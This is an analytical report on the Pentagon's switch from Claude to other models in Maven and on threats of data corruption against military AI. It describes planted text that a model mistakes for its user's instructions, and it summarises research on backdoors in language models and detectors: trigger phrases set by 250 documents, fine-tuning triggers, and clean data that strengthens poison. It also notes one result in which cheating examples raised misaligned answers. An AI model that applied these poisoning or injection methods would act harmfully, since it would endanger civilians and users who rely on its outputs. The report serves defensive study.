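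The majority's argument applies to every AI supplier, which is its larger weakness. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are equally opaque, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other such models. A company that accepts "any lawful use" has less reason to interfere, but it can still change its next model. Changing supplier therefore made an open dispute less likely but did not remove the technical risk.

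Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. Thayer (2026), by contrast, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call the first one a threat to national security.

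Without access, Anthropic also could not enforce its bans through the software or see whether the Pentagon was obeying them, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

### The models that replaced Claude

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September Michael said all Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". He said the transition across the military's classified systems was about 90 percent complete and that he expected to finish it by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven therefore met the 180-day deadline, but the Pentagon as a whole missed it.

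Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". He did not say which model does which job, or whether Maven also uses Google's Gemini. He also gave no exact date for the switch. It probably happened in June or July, since Claude was apparently still Maven's language model at the start of June and Grok was running there by mid-June. If so, the Pentagon changed models shortly before or during the July bombing around the Strait of Hormuz.

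In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar added that the change had not affected operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. Sankar and Michael are both well placed to know that Claude is gone, but they also have reasons to describe the change as painless.

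Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. Having several models in Maven would reduce that risk, provided staff keep more than one ready for each task, but it would not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Croxton reported that Maven has replaced several older systems. Replacing Maven would mean rebuilding the data feeds, the common data model and the approval process. Palantir can also change its product with each update, so the majority's argument about Anthropic applies to Palantir too.

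### What needs testing after a change of model

Claude models don't change once installed, and a new version replaces the old one completely. According to the evidence in the California case, evaluators test a new version before approving it by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with people's answers and with baseline results for models. Switching to another company's model calls for at least as much testing. The computer-vision models are separate, so their earlier accuracy results can still be used, but anything that passes through the language model needs checking again.

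For example, a planner might ask for the missile batteries that most threaten shipping. One model might search for the batteries with the longest range and another for those that have fired most recently. Both readings are sensible, but they would put different sites at the top of the list. Testers could run a few hundred past questions through both models and have analysts examine every site that appears on only one model's list.

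Summaries need larger tests because the dangerous errors may be rare. Minab is an obvious reason to check whether a model keeps the date of the last review when it summarises a target's file. If the model dropped the date from one summary in 200, a test of 100 summaries would show no such errors about 61 percent of the time. Testers would need about 600 summaries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

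Staff may also have built their own assistants and functions in Maven while it ran on Claude, and instructions that worked well with Claude may work badly with Grok. Testers would have to find these tools before they could check them. Users who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong also need time to learn this about Grok.

Michael's comparison covered which models users liked and how fast the models were, but not how often they made mistakes. Sankar's statement that operations were unaffected doesn't establish the error rate either, because staff would notice within hours if Maven stopped answering questions but might not notice for months if it left out dates slightly more often than before.

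## The warning that enemies will corrupt military data

A new model could pass all of these tests and still mislead its users if an enemy had changed the data it works from. Sam Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warned of this in *The Data Is the Target*, published on the law and security website Lawfare on 19 November. Homeland Security Newswire carried a report with the same wording that month, but it is probably a reprint, so it shouldn't count as a second source. Probasco had also written the 2024 study of Maven and, with Burtell and colleagues, had examined the safety of AI decision support more generally in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*.

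### The argument

Bresnick and Probasco write that the growing use of AI to analyse huge datasets "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Armed forces rely on AI that combines large amounts of data.
2. An enemy can alter some of that data.
3. Altering it therefore becomes a way to fight.

Armed forces clearly rely on such AI. Bresnick and Probasco point to Maven's use in targeting decisions in Iran, and to decision support systems that Russia, China and Israel are adopting for tasks ranging from logistics to cyber operations. They note that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

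Some military data is easier for an enemy to alter than other data. An enemy can easily park a dummy launcher in a field, for example, but few people could edit a classified target list.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that corrupting data is worth the trouble. An enemy could hide its launchers, keep moving them or bomb the headquarters instead. Corrupting data works as a strategy only if it changes commanders' decisions predictably enough for the enemy to plan around. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a country that plants false data usually can't tell whether anyone has believed it.

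Bresnick and Probasco add that the change has "potentially profound implications" for civilian uses of data. One reason is that civilian and military systems use many of the same sources. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Maven searches information from data brokers, social media, satellites and military sensors. If Iran falsified ship positions to mislead the US Navy, merchant captains would receive the false positions too. And if an army marked its bases as schools on public maps, targeting officers would have reason to distrust the label on real schools.

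The United States might also be tempted to corrupt data. According to another article in Lawfare, an adversary, likely Iran, has used commercial location data from mobile phones to track and target US forces in the Middle East. The adversary did not need to alter the data, but the Pentagon now has a motive to plant false locations in it. Those could also mislead ordinary businesses that buy from the same brokers.

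The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, from the US Military Academy at West Point, finds no solid historical precedent for how international law should treat data poisoning. It compares the tactic with contaminating the petrol of an armoured vehicle, which soon damages a recognisable military object and has few consequences for civilians. When both soldiers and civilians use the poisoned data, the damage might come much later and affect people with no connection to the war, which makes it harder to say who attacked what.

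### Four routes into a targeting system

The fictional radar site on the headland can show how each route would work against a system like Maven.

An enemy can get false information into Maven's data feeds by deceiving the sensors, without tampering with the software. It might build a dummy radar trailer, transmit an imitation of the radar's signal or have a ship broadcast a false position. The computer-vision model then draws a yellow box round the dummy. The model has arguably made no mistake, because the dummy does look like a radar. The likely result is a wasted bomb, or a strike on whoever is near the dummy. An enemy can also change how a real radar looks so that the model misses it. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI model's input can manipulate its output, according to the programme description for SABER, a US defence research effort on securing battlefield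 AI (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, 2025).

Altering stored records requires access to a database or to somebody who has it. An intruder might move the radar's coordinates, change its category or delete the clinic from the no-strike list, so that no blue box appears. Maven's common data model would attach the false entry to the object on the map, and the recommender and the language model would then use it. An intruder could also alter records about American forces. A false fuel figure, for example, could lead the recommender to pick an aircraft that can't reach the target. An altered record can last a long time, since even the record at Minab, which was outdated rather than altered, remained uncorrected for years.

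Poisoned training data affects the models themselves. The Modern War Institute describes a hypothetical system that learns to recognise armoured vehicles, where poisoning can happen as the developers collect a large number of training images. An attacker might attach wrong labels to the images, which is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, but the attacker alters the images so that the model learns the wrong association. Either method could make the model miss radar trailers while it recognised everything else. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model trained on poisoned data can learn subtly incorrect behaviour that is difficult to detect afterwards.

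Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text that the Pentagon did not select. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected to commercial models in military targeting partly because their data contains personal information. According to Defense One (2024), they argued more broadly that bad data would make innocent civilians more likely to become targets and that adversaries could easily game the tools.

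Enemies can plant text that a language model reads while it is in use. For example, staff might upload a forged report to Maven claiming that the headland radar moved inland last month. The model could repeat the claim in a summary, where it would look like a finding from the whole file. Planted text can also contain instructions that a model mistakes for its user's. OODA Loop describes reports that Russia is seeding the internet with false material for AI models to learn from and repeat, and suggests that an ambitious state could produce thousands of fake technical articles. A model could absorb such material during training or retrieve it later in a search.

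IAPS says the possible consequences of such failures include mistaking civilian sites for military ones, underestimating harm to bystanders and recommending actions that escalate a conflict. It says researchers have observed the underlying faults in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than a case from a war.

The ways of corrupting data that could do the most damage are generally the hardest to use. A dummy radar is cheap, but it misleads people about only one place, perhaps for a few hours. Poisoned training pictures could make a model miss objects wherever it is used, but an enemy has to plant them long before the fighting, without knowing which pictures the developers will keep or how they will test the model.

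### Stolen, unavailable and altered data in 2026

Altered data gives its users false beliefs, while theft and loss of access do not. Stolen data is still correct for its owner, and when data is unavailable, staff know that they are missing something. Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved theft or possible theft.

Hackers reached the Homeland Security Information Network in late May and early June, according to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026). Federal, state and local governments use this network to share intelligence and coordinate emergency responses. The department confirmed an incident on 2 July, Satter (2026) reported in *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach*. DiMolfetta (2026) found in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* that the department's staff had twice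 dismissed the intrusion as a false alarm. These missed detections are worrying for databases of targets too, because an intruder who wants to alter records needs time to work unnoticed.

Two other incidents involved personnel records. Hackers stole data on thousands of FBI employees, including people in sensitive roles, according to *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (Sherman, 2026). In October a leak website published data on more than 40,000 Department of Homeland Security employees, some of whom worked in surveillance and human intelligence, according to *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (Reuters, 2026).

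On 24 November, news broke of a breach in a system whose work is closer to Maven's. Starks (2026) confirmed in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that hackers had entered an open-source intelligence system that serves the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The system helps analysts extract intelligence from public and commercial data, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). A CIA official said that the intrusion had disrupted an unclassified network but had not affected classified systems, and that the agency had resolved the problem. An intruder in such a system might be able to change what analysts find, but nobody has reported that this happened.

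Three days later, reports emerged of a breach in Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform. *US Air Force system hacked* (Sanders, 2026) reported that staff had discovered it during routine upgrade work, and that neither the culprit nor the extent of any theft was known. The article added that Cloud One also supports a command centre that stores air-defence radar data and tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported that the breach could put a vast amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. But *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the intrusion did not affect any classified or mission-critical systems. Both reports may be accurate, since logistics data can be sensitive without being classified.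 If an intruder had altered the munitions records, a planner might have assigned a bomb that was not available.

Stolen data can make later deception easier. Brian Sadler, a scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense that an adversary who knows what data an AI trained on can work out its likely blind spots and find ways to fool it. Stolen personnel files could similarly help someone impersonate an officer whose reports others trust.

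Iran's physical attacks made data unavailable, or threatened to. By 5 March drones had hit three Amazon Web Services facilities, according to a DefenseScoop headline collected by ThreatBeat. Fortune reported attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Bombing a data centre differs from corrupting data because the owner finds out at once and can switch to copies elsewhere. It could still help an enemy deceive staff by leaving them fewer sources to compare. No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted Maven.

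False information was common during the war, but most of it was aimed at the public. A July report by the security company Recorded Future (2026) covers Iranian efforts to exaggerate the country's military effectiveness. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) describes AI-generated photographs of F-35 fighters and fake videos of a strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The videos were unlikely to mislead CENTCOM, because the US Navy knows whether its carrier has been hit. A fake video of a launcher in an Iranian village would be harder to dismiss. As the first strikes began, hackers also sent a notification to potentially millions of people through BadeSaba, a prayer app used by Iranians, according to Fortune (2026).

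There is less public evidence about decoys and false position signals. Analysts at Pole Star Defense warned in August that ships were increasingly faking their positions (Edwards, 2026, *Pole Star Analysts*). The company sells maritime intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and a general rise in spoofing doesn't establish that a false position misled American targeting staff. A dummy launcher destroyed by a missile counts as a target struck unless a damage assessment identifies it as a dummy, and the published total of 13,000 doesn't separate decoys from real targets. Decoys might partly explain why President Trump's estimate of the share of Iran's missiles destroyed was lower in May than in March, but new production or an overestimate in March could also explain it.

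No altered data is publicly known to have reached Maven. This is only weak evidence that none did, since successfully corrupted data looks like ordinary data and the Pentagon would probably classify any case it found. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed. This does not rule out corruption either, because a system that works as programmed will still produce false results from false data.

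### Objections to the warning

Deception in war is much older than AI. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince Germany that the main attack would come near Calais, and German intelligence officers believed it. Decoys and spoofed positions are modern versions of the same methods, and even planted text resembles the false reports of a double agent.

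The reply is that AI has changed the scale. Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned about AI-enabled deception in August. Bradley's headquarters has dealt with AI-generated hoaxes, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story. Bradley was particularly concerned that hostile AI agents could enter databases and change information unnoticed. Air & Space Forces Magazine had earlier raised the possibility that adversaries would interfere with battlefield decisions as fast as machines make them.

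Putting the data in one system adds to the risk. A false entry in one of the separate systems that Maven replaced might stay there, and somebody comparing printouts might notice a discrepancy. In Maven, the same entry can reach every user. But a correction can reach them just as quickly, so having one system helps the defender once somebody has noticed the error.

A more serious objection is that combining many sources exposes a false one. If a satellite image shows a radar but nobody has ever intercepted a signal from it, an analyst should be suspicious. Bradley also gave an example of how combining sources helps. He credited close coordination of intelligence, cyber support and AI models for the rescue by US forces in April of a pilot whose F-15 had come down behind enemy lines.

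This gives less protection if the sources can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that three reports each have a 10 percent chance of being false, independently of one another. All three will be false in only 1 of 1,000 cases. Now suppose that in 2 percent of cases an enemy builds a dummy that makes all three false at once. The chance that they are all false rises to about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times as high. A fourth report would help only if the same dummy did not make it false too. Allied planners in 1944 faked several kinds of evidence together for this reason.

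CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which officials see an AI system confirm that an adversary has broken a ceasefire, with sensor data, video and several streams of verification all in agreement. The officials would find this very persuasive, and they should if the streams are independent. But three news reports that repeat one forged video are a single source, and software that counts them as three would make the forgery look better supported.

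Cross-checking also works less well when the enemy wants to hide something. An enemy has to make several sources agree to invent a radar, but may only have to make one disagree to protect a real one, so that the target fails validation or waits for another look. A strict rule against attacking on conflicting evidence would protect civilians from invented targets, but it would also give the enemy an easy way to delay attacks on real ones. Blake argues in a Defense Daily opinion piece, *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, that commanders will fall back on the slower methods AI was supposed to replace if they can't be certain that nobody has tampered with the data. An enemy could therefore gain from corrupting data even if the Americans detect it.

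The remaining objection is that the most important networks are classified and hard to reach, and the incidents of 2026 largely support this. Officials said the breaches at the CIA and in Cloud One did not extend to classified systems, and the Homeland Security network holds unclassified information. An enemy would probably need an insider or a much better intrusion than any of these to edit the no-strike list.

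But much of the data starts outside those networks. Maven draws on many feeds, and Blake argues that many points of entry make it harder to verify that data is accurate and hasn't been tampered with. A commercial satellite can photograph a dummy radar, and the picture can pass every security check into a classified system because nobody has altered the file. The objection is therefore strong against altered records but has almost no force against decoys. Its force against poisoned training data and planted text is somewhere in between, depending on how much outside material the developers and staff use.

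### Defences for the data

The main defences are records of origin, cross-checks and test data. A record of origin lists who created an item, when, and every change since. A digital signature can reveal later changes. Cross-checks compare an item with evidence from another source. Test data consists of examples whose correct answers the staff already know. They can run these examples through the system regularly to see whether its answers change.

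| Route | Most useful defence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False signals for sensors | A different type of sensor, or a second look some days later | A decoy that imitates both the look and the signal |
| Altered stored records | Signed edits and a protected copy for comparison | A false entry by an authorised user |
| Poisoned training data | Test pictures from a separate source | Objects and conditions that the tests leave out |
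| Planted text | The origin and date of each claim in a summary | A forgery that other documents repeat |

Comparing a whole list of stored records with a protected copy detects tampering much better than checking a sample. Suppose an intruder changed five entries in a list of 16,000, roughly the implied size of the full target list for Iran. Analysts who rechecked 500 entries at random would have about a 15 percent chance of finding any of the five. Software that compared the whole list with the copy would find all five, unless the intruder had also changed the copy. Analysts would then use the record of who made each change to separate those edits from legitimate updates.

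Neither method would have helped at Minab, because the protected copy would have contained the same outdated label. A signature shows that a record has not changed since somebody approved it. Somebody has to examine the site again to find out whether the record was correct when it was approved and whether it still is.

That takes time, and critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Software can check signatures in milliseconds, so most of the delay would come from items that fail a check and need a person to review them. Staff may be most tempted to skip those reviews when they are running out of targets. A source told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders have worked through their prepared target list and start demanding new targets.

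Defense One also quoted a warning that users must be able to critique what AI shows them, so that a "false presentation of things" does not fool them. It found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its users sharp or monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason. The Army has at least begun to treat data as a design problem in *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study of AI-enabled command systems. Designing checks in early should be easier than adding them to software that already has 100,000 users.

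### Should the United States poison its enemies' data?

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published in June 2025, argues that the United States should covertly make its adversaries' AI less reliable. If China or Russia chooses targets with AI, corrupting that AI could weaken an attack without killing anyone. An adversary that merely suspected corruption might also slow down to check its data, as Blake expects American commanders to do.

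The same article concedes that adversaries could use these techniques against American intelligence, targeting and logistics. It calls this an asymmetric competition and concludes that the United States must prepare defences at the same time. The asymmetry may not favour the United States, because with so many Maven users and data feeds, its military probably has more to lose from distrust of data than Iran does, though perhaps not more than China. American restraint would not stop others from trying these techniques, but an American programme might produce methods that leak, and would weaken any later American objection to their use.

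The effects on civilians are a stronger reason for caution. Corrupting an enemy's model so that it overlooks American tanks is relatively safe for bystanders, but making it detect tanks where there are none could lead the enemy to fire missiles at lorries, farm machinery or houses. The United States would then have helped to choose where those missiles landed. A policy that allowed the military only to hide real targets would avoid much of this danger, although a model that has learned to overlook one kind of vehicle may also make mistakes about others. The United States would find it hard to test for those mistakes without access to the enemy's finished system.

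## Experiments with corrupted data

An enemy could corrupt a system like Maven by poisoning its training data, a method researchers have measured in detail. The results vary widely with the type of model. A few hundred documents can plant a hidden response in a language model, but in a Dutch test on pictures of military vehicles, an attack had much effect only when about a third of the training pictures were false.

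### How false examples teach a hidden response

A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to bring the model's answers closer to the right ones. The model learns to distinguish a radar trailer from a lorry by whatever features best predict the labels, including ones a person would ignore, rather than by a rule someone has written.

If somebody adds 100 pictures of radar trailers with an odd marking, all labelled "lorry", to a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled pictures of radar trailers and lorries, the false labels can still affect the model, because none of the correct pictures shows the marking. The model can fit every picture by classifying radar trailers as lorries only when the marking appears. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor and the marking its trigger.

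Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor, because a model that has one can score as well as a clean model on pictures without the marking. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) notes that such models have low error on both their corrupted training data and clean test data.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage would need to plant far more documents to affect a large model than a small one.

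Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch on between 6 and 260 billion tokens, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

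The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks ended with a rise above 200.

The table uses the standard amount of text for each model size. The last column shows how many poisoned documents, at an average length of 1,680 tokens, would make up 0.1 percent of the data, the share used in an earlier experiment.

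| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could write the 250 documents the attack needed. If it had needed 0.1 percent of the training data, planting enough documents to affect the largest model would have been a very large task. The extra clean text did not protect the larger models, and collecting more text from the internet also gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

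The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch more than 80 percent of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

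Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. More complex behaviour might need more documents. A model's size is less likely to protect it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, tested 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues cite it as showing that larger models are more susceptible.

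*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, however, reports an attack that depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than a fixed number. In that experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked just as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model's output can carry faint statistical traces of its other behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they repeated the training with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users added, the resulting model answered in German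 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The same effect appeared in three other settings. In one, old-fashioned bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. In another, examples of cheating on graded tasks made a model give more harmful answers in general. The percentages in the table are for prompts or pictures that contained the trigger.

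| Hidden response | Model | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other digits read as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

This is probably because the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. Each contains both a task (continuing a list) and the name Michael, so the hidden trait could be linked to either. Training tends to link it to the task, which is more prominent, and the trait then doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

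Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

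The formula may also help explain the 250-document result. As the amount of clean data of the same kind grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The models in that study were all trained on billions of tokens of clean text, so they may already have reached that point. But the formula doesn't account for Gemma learning to answer in German without any clean data after training on about 50,000 poisoned examples.

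This is a problem for anyone who checks training data one batch at a time. A tester who trained a trial model on the 5,000 lists would see no German and might approve them, and the backdoor would appear only after somebody mixed them with other approved data. But the experiments used only two small language models, one very small image classifier, and poison that the researchers made themselves. The researchers fine-tuned the language models and did not test training from scratch. The type of clean data also mattered. In the experiment on misaligned answers, the rate was 9.7 percent when general instructions replaced the matching clean data. With mathematics problems instead, it was 6.0 percent, no higher than with the poison alone.

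### Detectors for aerial and military images

An enemy can also alter the object that the camera sees instead of the training data. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns designed to make a detector overlook cars seen from above. For the digital test, they inserted the patterns into existing pictures. The table shows the detector's mean average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses objects or marks things that are not there.

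| Pattern | On the roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Random | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Designed to fool the detector | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns, but their control test doesn't support this for the roof, where a random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The detector is therefore partly vulnerable to ordinary camouflage. The design mattered more for the detector's confidence that an object was present, which fell by 73 percent with the designed roof pattern and by 29 percent with the random one.

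The physical test used printed patterns on or around three real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. A detector can still find a car when its confidence falls. For example, if it normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and draws a box around anything above 0.5, the car's score would drop to between 0.18 and 0.67, so the detector would still mark some of the cars.

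These physical results may not be new, because their table's caption credits them to Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* had less success with printed patterns in desert scenes. It found the attacks brittle, and digital successes were very hard to reproduce on the ground. Distance is one likely problem. The printed roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, so in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels it would cover roughly four pixels by three, too few to show a detailed design.

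Experiments with mislabelled training images have had mixed results. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly taken from the ground. They digitally added a small patch to some of the training pictures and labelled the objects in them as military trucks. With 20 percent of the pictures altered this way, the patch caused the intended mistake at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent altered, it did so at most 52.2 percent of the time.

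By then the detector's F1 score on clean pictures, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, had also fallen from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop large enough to show up in a routine accuracy test. The rate at which it mistook other objects for trucks was often similar or higher without the patch, so it may have simply learned from the wrong labels rather than learned to respond to the patch.

Other studies disagree about how much of a detector's training data an attacker must poison. *BadDet+* (2026) found that earlier methods caused misclassification only in some detectors, and only when more than half of the data was poisoned. *CIS-BA* (2025), by contrast, reports an attack whose effect levelled off once about 0.9 percent of the data was poisoned, while normal detection remained stable. The TNO result should therefore not reassure anyone about attacks in general. For aerial and satellite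 images, *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that false labels and shifted boxes can make a detector misidentify an object or put it in the wrong place. A misplaced box would matter in targeting if staff took coordinates from it.

### What screening and retraining achieve

Liezenga and colleagues also built a screening tool that learns what ordinary pictures look like and flags any with a region it cannot reproduce well. Given one altered and one clean picture from the military set, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. It did little better than chance on the smallest patches. In their tests with 30 percent of the data poisoned, the smallest patch had the highest success rate, 39.4 percent, although they suggest that such patches may be too small to poison a model.

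Half the pictures in the screening test were altered, whereas a real training set would probably contain very few. The tool was right 95 percent of the time on a set of everyday pictures. Suppose it were equally accurate on clean and altered pictures, and staff used it on four million pictures of which 4,000 were altered. It would flag 3,800 of the altered pictures along with about 200,000 clean ones. Staff would need about 570 hours to check them all at ten seconds each. That's a reasonable amount of work for a military programme, but the 200 altered pictures the tool missed might still matter.

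Other screening methods also miss some attacks. Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, compared 20 models at recognising manipulated satellite images. Images with subtle pixel changes were the hardest to tell from authentic ones, and models that did well on benchmarks did not reliably recognise new kinds of manipulation. Testers can also examine the finished detector for backdoors, but *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing tools fail when an attack or a detector's design doesn't match their assumptions.

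Imperfect screening can still be useful. In the 250-document study, a filter that removed 150 of the documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker could plant more to compensate, but that would increase the risk of being noticed.

Retraining produced larger effects in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. They poisoned an eight-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning, then trained it further on about 100,000 clean examples, which cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They also trained models on examples that specifically corrected the unwanted behaviour, which was answering in German. About 100 of these reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

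This is consistent with the dilution study, which mixed the clean examples with the poison, whereas here they came after the model already had the backdoor. The researchers also knew which behaviour to correct, which a real defender might not. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that even very strong defences did little to stop, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived standard safety training.

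### How far the results apply to Maven

The 250-document result probably matters most for Maven's language models, because commercial developers train them on large amounts of public text. An attacker could realistically alter some of that text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. But they did not put their models through all the training that a commercial model receives before release, and that training might remove a planted response.

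The experiments also tested whether a model could be made to produce gibberish, which targeting staff would notice at once. It would be more dangerous for the model to leave out the date of the last review whenever a file concerned certain sites, but these experiments do not show how many corrupted documents that would take. The trigger would also have to appear in the questions or files that staff give the model, and an outsider can only guess what those contain.

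Maven's computer-vision models are harder for an outsider to poison. Their training set has included at least four million labelled images, so poisoning 30 percent of it would mean altering at least 1.2 million. Even 0.9 percent would be at least 36,000, which would take an insider or a compromised labelling contractor rather than someone posting pictures online. Far fewer images could be enough if detectors, like some language models, can be poisoned with a fixed number of examples whatever the size of the training set, but the studies of detectors reported percentages and did not test this.

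Altering a vehicle requires no access to the training data, which makes it the most practical of these attacks in a war. But Woo and Lee assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, and they tested YOLOv3, a design from 2018. Iran would presumably know much less about Maven's current models. A vehicle that the detector misses may still appear in another of Maven's feeds.

The dilution study suggests a different check for data that arrives from several contractors. Developers could train an extra copy of a detector without one contractor's images, run both versions on incoming pictures and have analysts review the cases where they disagree. A trigger in a picture might cause such a disagreement even if nobody knew what the trigger was. Twelve contractors would require twelve extra training runs, which is affordable for a small detector but far too expensive for a large commercial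 language model. The Pentagon also doesn't control the training of those commercial models.

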